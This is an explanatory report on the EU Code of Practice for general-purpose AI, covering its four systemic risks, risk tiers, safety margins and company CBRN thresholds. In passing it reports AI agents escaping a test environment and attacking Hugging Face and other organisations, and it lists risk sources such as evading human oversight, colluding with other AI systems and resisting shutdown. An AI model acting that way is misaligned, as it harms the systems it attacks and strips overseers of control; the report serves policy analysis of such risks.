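# Systemic risk categories and acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

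## The AI Act, the Code and the list of four risks

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models. Companies that follow it can use it to show that they meet certain duties under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to the most advanced models. It lists four risks that a company must assess for each such model: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The company sets its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, applies them, and reports the outcome to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.

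### Which models the law covers

In the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Every provider of such a model must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties.

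Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to those capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the products and companies that depend on it. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

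The standard therefore changes over time, since "most advanced" means something different each year. It is also fairly narrow. On a strict reading, if a much weaker model could cause the same harm just as easily, the harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities and the risk is not systemic, however serious it may be.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model nevertheless does not present systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on factors such as its number of users, and in either case the duties can begin without proof that the model is dangerous.

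In a statement published with the safety chapter in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the chapter's drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise that threshold, make the presumption easier to contest, or look for thresholds that do not depend on computing power alone.

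Article 55(1) gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
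- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against attack.

The article does not list risks or set a level at which a risk becomes too high. A provider with only the Act would have to work out both for itself. The Code supplies the list and a procedure for setting the level, in which the provider defines tiers of risk and decides which it can accept.

### What the Code is and who has signed it

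Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security Chapter, which contains ten commitments, applies to those whose models carry systemic risk. The central commitments require a provider to adopt a Framework, a standing document on how it assesses, accepts and mitigates systemic risks, and to send the AI Office, before it releases a model, a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. Providers publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks.

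The Code creates no legally binding obligations of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out when the Code came out. The duties come from the Act and apply to providers whether or not they sign. Signing gives them a recognised way to show compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance another way.

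*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy by one of the drafting vice-chairs, reproduces the Code's objectives in full. They include the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so the AI Office could in principle accept that a company had followed the Code and still find it in breach of Article 55. A company that stays outside the Code has to persuade the AI Office that its alternative is adequate, without an agreed text to point to.

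The European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code on 9 September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Pleias. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) put the first group at about 26. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and it was still absent from the list in September 2026, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

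A signatory with no model in the systemic-risk class has no obligations under the Safety and Security Chapter. If the drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 providers is roughly right, and some of those providers have not signed, the chapter probably binds far fewer than the 21 companies on the list.

### How Appendix 1 arrives at four risks

A Signatory draws up its list of systemic risks partly through an open search, in which it collects candidate risks, considers their nature and sources, and keeps those that qualify as systemic. It also adds the four "specified systemic risks" regardless of what the search finds. Appendix 1 of the chapter contains the material for both parts of the list.

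The search starts from five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These are the five objects of harm in Article 3(65), and they overlap, according to the appendix. The examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material, as well as risks to privacy, public mental health, democratic processes and non-human welfare.

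A candidate then has to have three essential characteristics, which restate the legal definition: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can propagate at scale. Six contributing characteristics also inform the decision:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities, or emerges only at the frontier;
- it grows with the model's reach;
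- it can materialise faster than anyone can respond;
- it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions;
- its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The appendix does not weight these six or set a minimum number that a risk must have. Two providers could therefore assess the same risk against the same list and disagree about whether it qualifies. In cases of doubt, Signatories are to interpret the appendix in good faith, in light of the definition of systemic risk and the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

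The appendix also lists possible sources of systemic risk, and describes the list as non-exhaustive.

| Kind of source | Meaning | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the model is able to do | 14 | Offensive cyber skills, long-horizon planning, evading human oversight, automating AI research |
| Propensities | What the model tends to do | 10 | Misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, "colluding" with other AI systems |
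| Affordances and other sources | The means and setting that others give the model | 13 | Access to tools, number of users, level of human oversight, ease of removing its guardrails |

The distinction matters because the danger a model poses depends on more than its capabilities. A model that can write working attack code is more dangerous with internet access and a hundred million users than in a sealed laboratory. A model that can deceive its operators may have little tendency to do so, and a test of the ability will not reveal the tendency.

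The four specified risks, in Appendix 1.4, are these:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model could enable attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making them much easier for malicious actors to obtain or much more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** humans could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
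- **Harmful manipulation:** a model could enable someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Three of these definitions concern what a model *enables*, which typically means what a person with bad intentions could do with its help. The fourth risk, loss of control, can come from the model's own behaviour without any such person. To assess it, a provider has to look at the model's propensities as well as its capabilities, and evidence about how much the model helps an attacker is of little use.

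Fundamental rights are one of the five types, but the list of four mentions them only in the definition of harmful manipulation. However, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's announcement on the start of enforcement put "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four as a risk that providers of the most advanced models must address. Under the Code, a Signatory addresses such threats if its open search finds them to be systemic. Whether the fixed list should have been longer is disputed.

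### Supervision since August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

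Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents and information, evaluate models itself and require corrective measures. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported this power and said the Commission was also building its own test environments to avoid relying solely on providers' accounts. Fines for providers of general-purpose models run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An implementing regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers practical matters such as how providers must grant access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the work, according to The Brussels Times'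 *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

The AI Office used the new powers within the month, but accounts differ on the day. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post in which she discussed the matter that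 weekend, and 29 August, a Saturday, is probably the date of that post.

There were two sets of requests, which press reports sometimes treat as one. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. On safety, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models, without naming them, how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on their Article 55 duties.

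The requests followed incidents over the summer. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of three organisations. On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. A few days later, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quoted Virkkunen, who still described investigations as a possible next step. Mid-October reports that the Commission had already opened an investigation into the two companies, such as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, therefore seem to overstate what had happened. Virkkunen also said that the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked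 an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Neither the newsletter, dated 24 November, nor the opening of Mätzler's analysis of 2 December mentions a formal proceeding, a model evaluation or a fine.

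It is not settled whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers say it covers only models on the market, and these models were being tested. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The Act's wording gives some support to both views. Article 55(1) covers risks that stem from a model's development, but the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Under the Code, signatories have less room to argue that testing is exempt, because they have committed to assessing and mitigating systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary commitment cannot extend the law, and a court may eventually have to decide whether the Act applies.

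Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders to go further. Their open letter, which Uuk also summarised, calls on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. The signatories also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. The drafters of the safety chapter had raised a related concern in July 2025, when they backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

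## How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

Once a Signatory has listed the risks, it must decide whether each one is acceptable before it releases the model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the procedure in Commitments 2 to 4 of the Safety and Security Chapter. The Signatory works out how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model, estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, and applies criteria it has already written into its Framework. It may go ahead if the risks are acceptable; otherwise, it adds safeguards and repeats the procedure.

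The Signatory must complete the full procedure at least once before release. It must repeat the procedure if something seriously undermines the case for accepting the risks, such as a serious incident or a large gain in capability, and generally every six months for its most capable models. In between, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, for instance each time the computing power used in training passes a certain amount.

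### From scenarios to an estimate

For each risk on the list, the Signatory develops scenarios of how the harm might come about (Measure 2.2). In a scenario for cyber offence, a small criminal group might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software, write code that exploits it and attack many hospitals at once. The Signatory decides how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them, as long as both the number and the level of detail are "appropriate". The glossary defines this word, which recurs throughout the chapter, as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. "Best practice" means what providers of such models accept among themselves as working best. "State of the art" is more demanding and means the forefront of research, governance and technology.

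The Signatory then collects evidence that does not depend on the model, such as incident records, scientific literature, expert interviews and information about what rival models can do (Measure 3.1). It also tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art (Measure 3.2), including question sets, practical tasks, adversarial testing and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Some testing must be open-ended, because fixed tests mostly detect what their designers thought to look for.

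A test score can understate what a model can do, because the same model may score higher with better prompts, more computing time or extra tools. The technical work of bringing out a model's full ability is called "elicitation". If testers do too little of it, the model looks safer than it is.

Scores alone do not show how much harm is likely, so the Signatory also uses risk modelling (Measure 3.3) to trace the steps by which a scenario could lead to harm. For example, the model in the hospital scenario might be very good at finding flaws but poor at staying undetected inside a network. The attack would then still depend on skilled people.

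Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", a position in a matrix such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages combined with a range of damages in euros. The Code accepts all of these formats, although some commit the Signatory to much more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Signatory puts the yearly chance of a major attack at 1–5% and the damage at €1–10 billion. Multiplying the low figures gives an expected loss of €10 million a year, and multiplying the high figures gives €500 million. That range is wide, but an outsider can still dispute it, whereas "moderate" would be hard to prove wrong because it could describe either end.

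Whether a risk with such an estimate is acceptable depends on the Signatory's own acceptance criteria. The Code has no rule for deciding this, and it does not name any combination of probability and damage as unacceptable.

### The conditions for a risk tier

Measure 4.1 requires the Signatory to define acceptance criteria for each risk, describe how it will use them, and justify why using them ensures that the risk is acceptable. The Signatory must also explain how it will use the criteria to decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. The criteria must include risk tiers for the four specified risks, but the Signatory may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are not suitable.

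A tier corresponds to a certain level of systemic risk, and the Code attaches three conditions to the way a Signatory defines its tiers.

The definition must refer to the model's capabilities. The Signatory may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures, but cannot use them alone. One practical reason is that a company can test capabilities before release, while the probability of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, what other tools they have and how good the defences are. The requirement also fits the legal definition of systemic risk, which is tied to high-impact capabilities.

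A drawback of basing a tier purely on capabilities is that a model anyone can download falls in the same tier as an equally capable one that runs only on the Signatory's own monitored servers. The Signatory has to account for the difference elsewhere, mainly in the safeguards it requires.

A tier must be **measurable**, meaning that it must be possible to find out whether a model has reached it. A tier defined as "could contribute to catastrophic harm" would probably fail this condition, while "solves at least 60% of the tasks in a named test without human help" would pass. Many definitions fall in between. For example, "gives substantial help to a person with basic training" becomes measurable only when the Signatory adds which study it will run and what result counts as substantial. The Code does not require a number, and its glossary does not define "measurable".

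At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. Otherwise a Signatory could end its scale at its present model, and a much more capable successor would still fall in the same tier. The condition also makes the Signatory think ahead, because its Framework must forecast when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

The tier that has not yet been reached need not be one at which the company would stop. Under Measure 4.1, a risk does not become unacceptable just because a model has entered a particular tier; the consequences depend on what the Framework says about that tier. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe in broad terms the safety and security mitigations that the Signatory would need once a model reaches each tier. At a low tier, it might be enough to train the model to refuse certain requests. At a higher one, the company might have to limit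 access to vetted customers and protect the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, against well-funded thieves.

A tier is therefore closer to a conditional promise than to a ceiling. The company promises to have certain protections in place if the model has certain capabilities. The usefulness of that promise depends on how detailed it is. "Enhanced monitoring" is arguably a high-level description of a mitigation, but it would be difficult to show that a company had failed to provide it.

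The duty to justify the criteria is meant to connect capabilities with risk. A Signatory has to explain why a model that scores below 60% on its test, or above 60% with certain safeguards, poses an acceptable risk. The decision must take into account at least the information from the earlier steps, including the estimate of probability and severity, so a Signatory that put a model in a low tier but estimated a high risk could not simply ignore the estimate. However, the Code does not define "acceptable", so Signatories have no external standard for how much risk they can justify.

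### The safety margin

When it applies its criteria, the Signatory must include a safety margin. According to Samwald and colleagues, the margin has to be appropriate for the risk and take account of possible errors and changes in three areas:

- the sources of the risk, for example if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example if testers did not bring out the model's full ability, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
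- the mitigations, for example if users find ways to get round them or switch them off.

The Code does not prescribe how large the margin should be or what method to use. When a tier is based on a test score, the simplest approach is to add the margin to the model's score. The model counts as having reached the tier when *S* + *M* ≥ *T*, where *S* is its score, *M* is the margin and *T* is the score at which the tier starts.

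A margin of extra points on a capability test covers errors in the score and later gains in capability, but not safeguards that fail. A filter that blocked 99% of harmful requests in testing may block far fewer once people share ways around it. A Signatory that relies on safeguards therefore needs a separate margin for them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A Framework contains a tier that starts at a score of 60% on a set of 200 tasks, and the Signatory uses a margin of 10 points. Its new model scores 52%. Adding the margin gives 62%, so the tier counts as reached. In effect, the Signatory has to act once a model scores 50%.

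Part of the 10-point margin covers chance alone. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the skill in question, the standard error of a 52% score is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 45% to 59%, roughly 7 points either side. If the Signatory adds its allowances together, that leaves 3 points for poor elicitation and later improvements, and better prompts alone could raise the score by that much. With 1,000 tasks, the interval would shrink to about 3 points either side, leaving about 7 points for elicitation and improvements. A reader of the Framework therefore needs to know both the margin and how the Signatory arrived at it.

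The next step depends on the mitigations the Framework attaches to the tier. Suppose these are a filter on the model's answers, access to the full version only for vetted customers, and stronger protection of the model's parameters.

1. If all three are in place, the Signatory assesses whether they make the risk acceptable. If it can justify that they do, it may release the model.
2. If the filter is not ready, the Signatory cannot find the risk acceptable under its own Framework. Measure 4.2 then bars it from proceeding. It has to hold back or restrict the release as necessary, and finish the filter.
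3. With the filter working, the Signatory goes through another round of risk identification, analysis and acceptance.

The model may well score 52% again in the new round, because a filter blocks requests without removing the underlying ability. The model still counts as having reached the tier, and the Signatory has to show that its safeguards are now good enough. Suppose testers get past the filter in 3% of their attempts. A Framework that consists only of capability tiers and a list of safeguards doesn't specify whether 3% is acceptable, and neither does the Code, so a careful Signatory would decide in advance how well each safeguard has to work.

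If the 60% tier was the highest in the Framework, the Signatory should also add a higher one, say at 80%. On a literal reading, the Signatory could wait, because the measured score is still below 60% and Measure 4.1 mentions the margin only in connection with applying the criteria. But the same tier would then count as reached for one purpose and unreached for another, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of always having a higher tier that has not yet been reached.

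A Signatory might have to act even if the score were lower. If the model had scored 45%, the result with the margin would be 55%, and the model would not count as having reached the tier. But if the developers expected an update within weeks to add 8 points, the model would soon reach it. Measure 4.2 also applies when a Signatory can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable, so the Signatory would need to have the safeguards ready before going ahead with the update.

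### The decision and the reasons for it

Measure 4.2 covers a model's development and use as well as its release, and "use" includes use by the Signatory itself. A company therefore cannot avoid the decision by keeping a powerful model in-house. But the measure is less specific about development than about release. For release, it lists holding back, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. It does not mention pausing a training run, although that would seem to follow if the Signatory may proceed with development only when the risks are acceptable.

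The Code never requires a Signatory to give up on a model permanently. The Signatory can keep adding safeguards and reassessing until it finds the risks acceptable. This is reasonable if the safeguards really improve, but the Signatory may judge the same model several times, usually with money at stake, and it needs only one favourable result to proceed.

Under Measure 7.2, the Signatory's Model Report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the worked example, these conditions might include a new version that scores above 60% even without the margin, or a published method for getting past the filter. The report must also describe how the Signatory made the decision and whether outside evaluators or other external parties influenced it.

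Other parts of the Model Report allow the AI Office to check the reasoning. The Signatory must provide its risk estimates, all relevant test results, and a comparison between the risks when safeguards are in place and the risks when the model is fully elicited. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office requests them. Five samples can reveal a badly designed test or an obvious scoring mistake, but they are far too few to confirm a score of 52%.

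The AI Office does not approve models before release, but the Signatory must give it the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith, the Signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. If a condition that undermines the justification later occurs, the Signatory must update the report and repeat the full procedure.

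### Judging a model against other models

So far, the Signatory has judged its model against a fixed threshold. It may also want to compare the model with others, which it can do in two quite different ways.

Appendix 2 of the chapter allows a Signatory to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which will often be one of its own earlier models. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have gone through the full procedure with an acceptable result and a Model Report. The Signatory must also have enough information about the reference model, which the Code assumes for the Signatory's own models and for models where the Signatory has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

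The new model then has to meet these requirements:

- the Signatory does not foresee any materially different risk scenario;
- its scores on relevant quick benchmarks are no higher than those of the reference model, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- there are no known differences, for example in design, tools or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

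The Signatory makes the comparison separately for each risk. A new model that is better at programming but no better at biology could count as similarly safe for CBRN risks but not for cyber offence. If the model qualifies for a risk, the Signatory need not give outside evaluators free access to the model to monitor that risk after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the Signatory no longer has to update the Model Report every six months. Measure 4.1 does not exempt such models, so the Signatory still has to decide whether the risks are acceptable, but it can reuse earlier assessments that still apply.

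The rule saves work on small or weaker models, where a full set of new tests would add little. However, a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even though its provider never had to justify its risks under the Code. This will matter less as newer models overtake the old ones. The rule could also let small increases add up. If each model in a series scores one point more than the last, a Signatory could call every increase minor. Ten models later, the score would be 10 points higher, which is the entire margin in the worked example. The Code limits this by requiring newer reference models to have passed the full procedure, but that helps only if the Signatory compares each score with the tier as well as with the previous model.

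A marginal-risk clause lets a provider judge its model by the risk it adds beyond what comparable models already pose, and those models may themselves be unsafe. Suppose a competitor has released a model with weak safeguards that scores 70% on the test in the worked example. A provider with such a clause could argue that its own model, at 52%, adds little danger because anyone with bad intentions would use the competitor's. Appendix 2 would allow this argument only if the provider had detailed knowledge of the competitor's model and no reason to think that model's risks were unacceptable.

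The AI Office discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026 at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where it and the signatories talk about how to apply the Code. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, published two summaries of the discussion. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* says the clauses cover cases where a provider considers advancing its capabilities because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* refers instead to a provider changing its safety approach. Both report the position that providers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

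The German trade outlet Digital Magazin dates the AI Office's report on the meeting to 3 August and describes the conditions as strict requirements on evidence and procedure. It says a provider would have to document which competing model it uses for comparison and which checks it still carries out, and that the AI Office could reject the evidence. These details are in neither of CADE's summaries and may be the outlet's own view of how the rule would work in practice. The outlet also reports that the AI Office has not yet presented a final method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe.

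A serious argument for marginal-risk clauses is that when a dangerous capability is already widely available, a careful company that holds back may prevent very little harm and lose customers to a less careful rival. The Code accepts similar reasoning in one place. Under Commitment 6, a Signatory need not follow the rules on protecting a model from theft if anyone can download a more capable one, since a thief would gain nothing that is not already freely available.

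The theft exemption is narrow because it depends on a fact that others can check and that is very hard to reverse. A competitor's commercial service, by contrast, can close, add safeguards or exclude certain users, and a provider that had relied on it would then be adding much more risk than it had claimed. Two dangerous services can also do more harm than one, since they reach more people and an attacker blocked by one can try the other. If every provider used a clause based on competitors' services, each could cite the others to justify its own risk, and the accepted level of risk could rise even though no single step looked large.

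Whether such a clause is compatible with the Code depends on what it means for a risk to "stem from" a model. If it means only the risk that the model adds, a small addition to an existing danger might be acceptable. If it means all the harm that people could do with the model, the existence of a more dangerous model is no excuse. The second reading fits Measure 4.1 better, because a Signatory has to justify why each risk is acceptable, and an unacceptable risk does not become acceptable because the model adds only a little to it. The AI Office has still left room for exceptions. A provider that wants to use one would at least need to put the clause in its Framework and justify it like any other acceptance criterion.

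### Can limits that providers set themselves bind them?

The main objection to this procedure is that the companies with the most to gain from a release decide what level of risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office relies for enforcement on definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare. In her view, safety claims depend on choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without requiring providers to make them in a particular way.

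The Code leaves providers a lot of room to decide which risks are acceptable. For example, two companies might have models that score 60% on the same test, and both might add a margin of 10 points. One company's risk tier starts at 60%, so its model has reached the tier and needs the safeguards. The other's tier starts at 75%, so its model, at 70% with the margin, has not. Both companies may be following the Code if each can justify its threshold. They could also differ in their tests, their margins and the safeguards they attach to each tier, and an outsider might not notice that one was far more lenient.

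The usual reply is that limits a company writes for itself can still bind it, as long as it sets them in advance, justifies them and can be challenged on them.

The Code gives some support to the claim that the limits come first. A Signatory must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and must give the AI Office access to the unredacted document within five business days of confirmation, so it cannot wait until the Model Report to reveal its criteria. But two weeks before release, it may already know the model's test results, and it can also change the Framework later. The Code does not forbid a Signatory to raise a threshold that its model is about to reach, and it sets no separate lead time for updates. Every update does need a changelog that explains how and why the Framework changed, which would make raising the threshold embarrassing and open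 to question.

Signatories must justify their acceptance criteria in the Framework, and Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. Martino Lena's claim that providers do not have to disclose these choices as decisions therefore understates the duty on Signatories. Her claim is more accurate about disclosure to the public, which sees only summaries, and about providers outside the Code.

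Commitment 8 also creates some pressure inside the company against lenient thresholds, by requiring Signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risks. One way to do this is to have an executive monitor risk management without also running research or products. Although the company still pays this executive's salary, the executive has less reason to favour a lenient threshold.

The possibility of a challenge matters most because it is the only part of the reply that does not depend on the company. The European Commission has said that for signatories it will focus its enforcement on monitoring adherence to the Code, and it can use its powers under the Act to do so. According to Mondaq, a formal request for information must include a warning about possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers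 are not sufficient. These powers work well against a company that breaks its own rules. If its Framework requires a filter at a certain tier and it released the model without one, the AI Office has a clear standard to apply.

It is harder to challenge a company that keeps to lenient rules. The AI Office would have to show that a threshold of 75% is not "appropriate", or that the justification does not "ensure" an acceptable risk, and there is no official figure for comparison. It has access to all Signatories' Frameworks, so it can demand an explanation from a company whose threshold is much higher than the others. This comparison would help little if the whole industry were lenient, particularly since the Code defines best practice by what providers accept among themselves. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods for testing and estimation raises the standard of evidence but does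 not determine how much risk is acceptable.

Official guidance could narrow this gap. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets Commitment 8 by its wording, context and purpose, and turns the result into a detailed checklist. The Commission does not appear to have published a similar report on Commitment 4. Applying the same methods there would probably rule out extremes, such as a tier so high that no foreseeable model could reach it, because such a tier would defeat the purpose of having tiers. The methods would not show whether 60% or 75% was the right starting point.

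Even a successful challenge may come late, because the Model Report reaches the AI Office at about the time of release and a dispute over a threshold could take months. The Commission can still have a model restricted or withdrawn if it runs on the company's own servers. But if the company has published the parameters, people will already have copied them, and a recall cannot retrieve those copies.

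## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

The Code treats CBRN weapons and materials as a single risk. Under the definition in Appendix 1.4, a model poses this risk if it significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could achieve, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

The Code does not define "significantly", and the two tests are only a minimum. Its definition of CBRN risk also covers accidents. For example, a legitimate laboratory could release a dangerous organism after following bad advice from a model. The tiers that the large companies have published, however, deal almost entirely with deliberate misuse.

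### From uplift to tiers

Both tests depend on uplift. A company judges whether a model lowers barriers by looking at novices, who mostly fail without help. It looks at experts, who can already do some harm and might do much more with the model, to judge whether the model increases the potential impact. Companies with two tiers therefore tend to set the lower tier at helping novices with known weapons and the higher tier at helping experts with new ones.

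A rough formula for expected harm shows why a single tier for novices is not enough. The formula is *N* × *p* × *D*, where *N* is the number of people who try, *p* is the chance that each succeeds and *D* is the damage from one success. In an invented example, 1,000 novices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance and ten expert teams each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, so each group accounts for 0.01 expected successes. The expected harm from either group would rise tenfold if a model made the novices ten times as likely to succeed, or made each expert success ten times as damaging without changing the experts' chances. A study that counted successes among novices would not detect the increase in harm from experts.

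Uplift also depends on the baseline used for comparison. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the baseline ensures that small gains from successive models are counted together, even as earlier models become widely available. But researchers cannot easily recreate the conditions of 2021, so their studies usually compare a model with today's internet. Such a study can find little uplift even when the model has passed a threshold with an older baseline.

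### The companies' tiers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their tiers by what a model can help someone do. xAI sets a maximum for how often its model answers dangerous questions. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, the table uses the framework versions covered in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares company frameworks with Measure 4.1.

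| Company and document | Lower tier | Higher tier | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using known weapons | CB-2: can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Chemical and biological |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people | Chemical and biological |
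| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Uplift level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm on a severe scale | None | All four |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No capability tier; the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | None | Biology and chemistry in the test; all four in the refusal policy |

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar tiers for novices, and both are close to the Code's test about barriers. Anthropic uses "basic technical training" to mean something like an undergraduate science degree, and its tier covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

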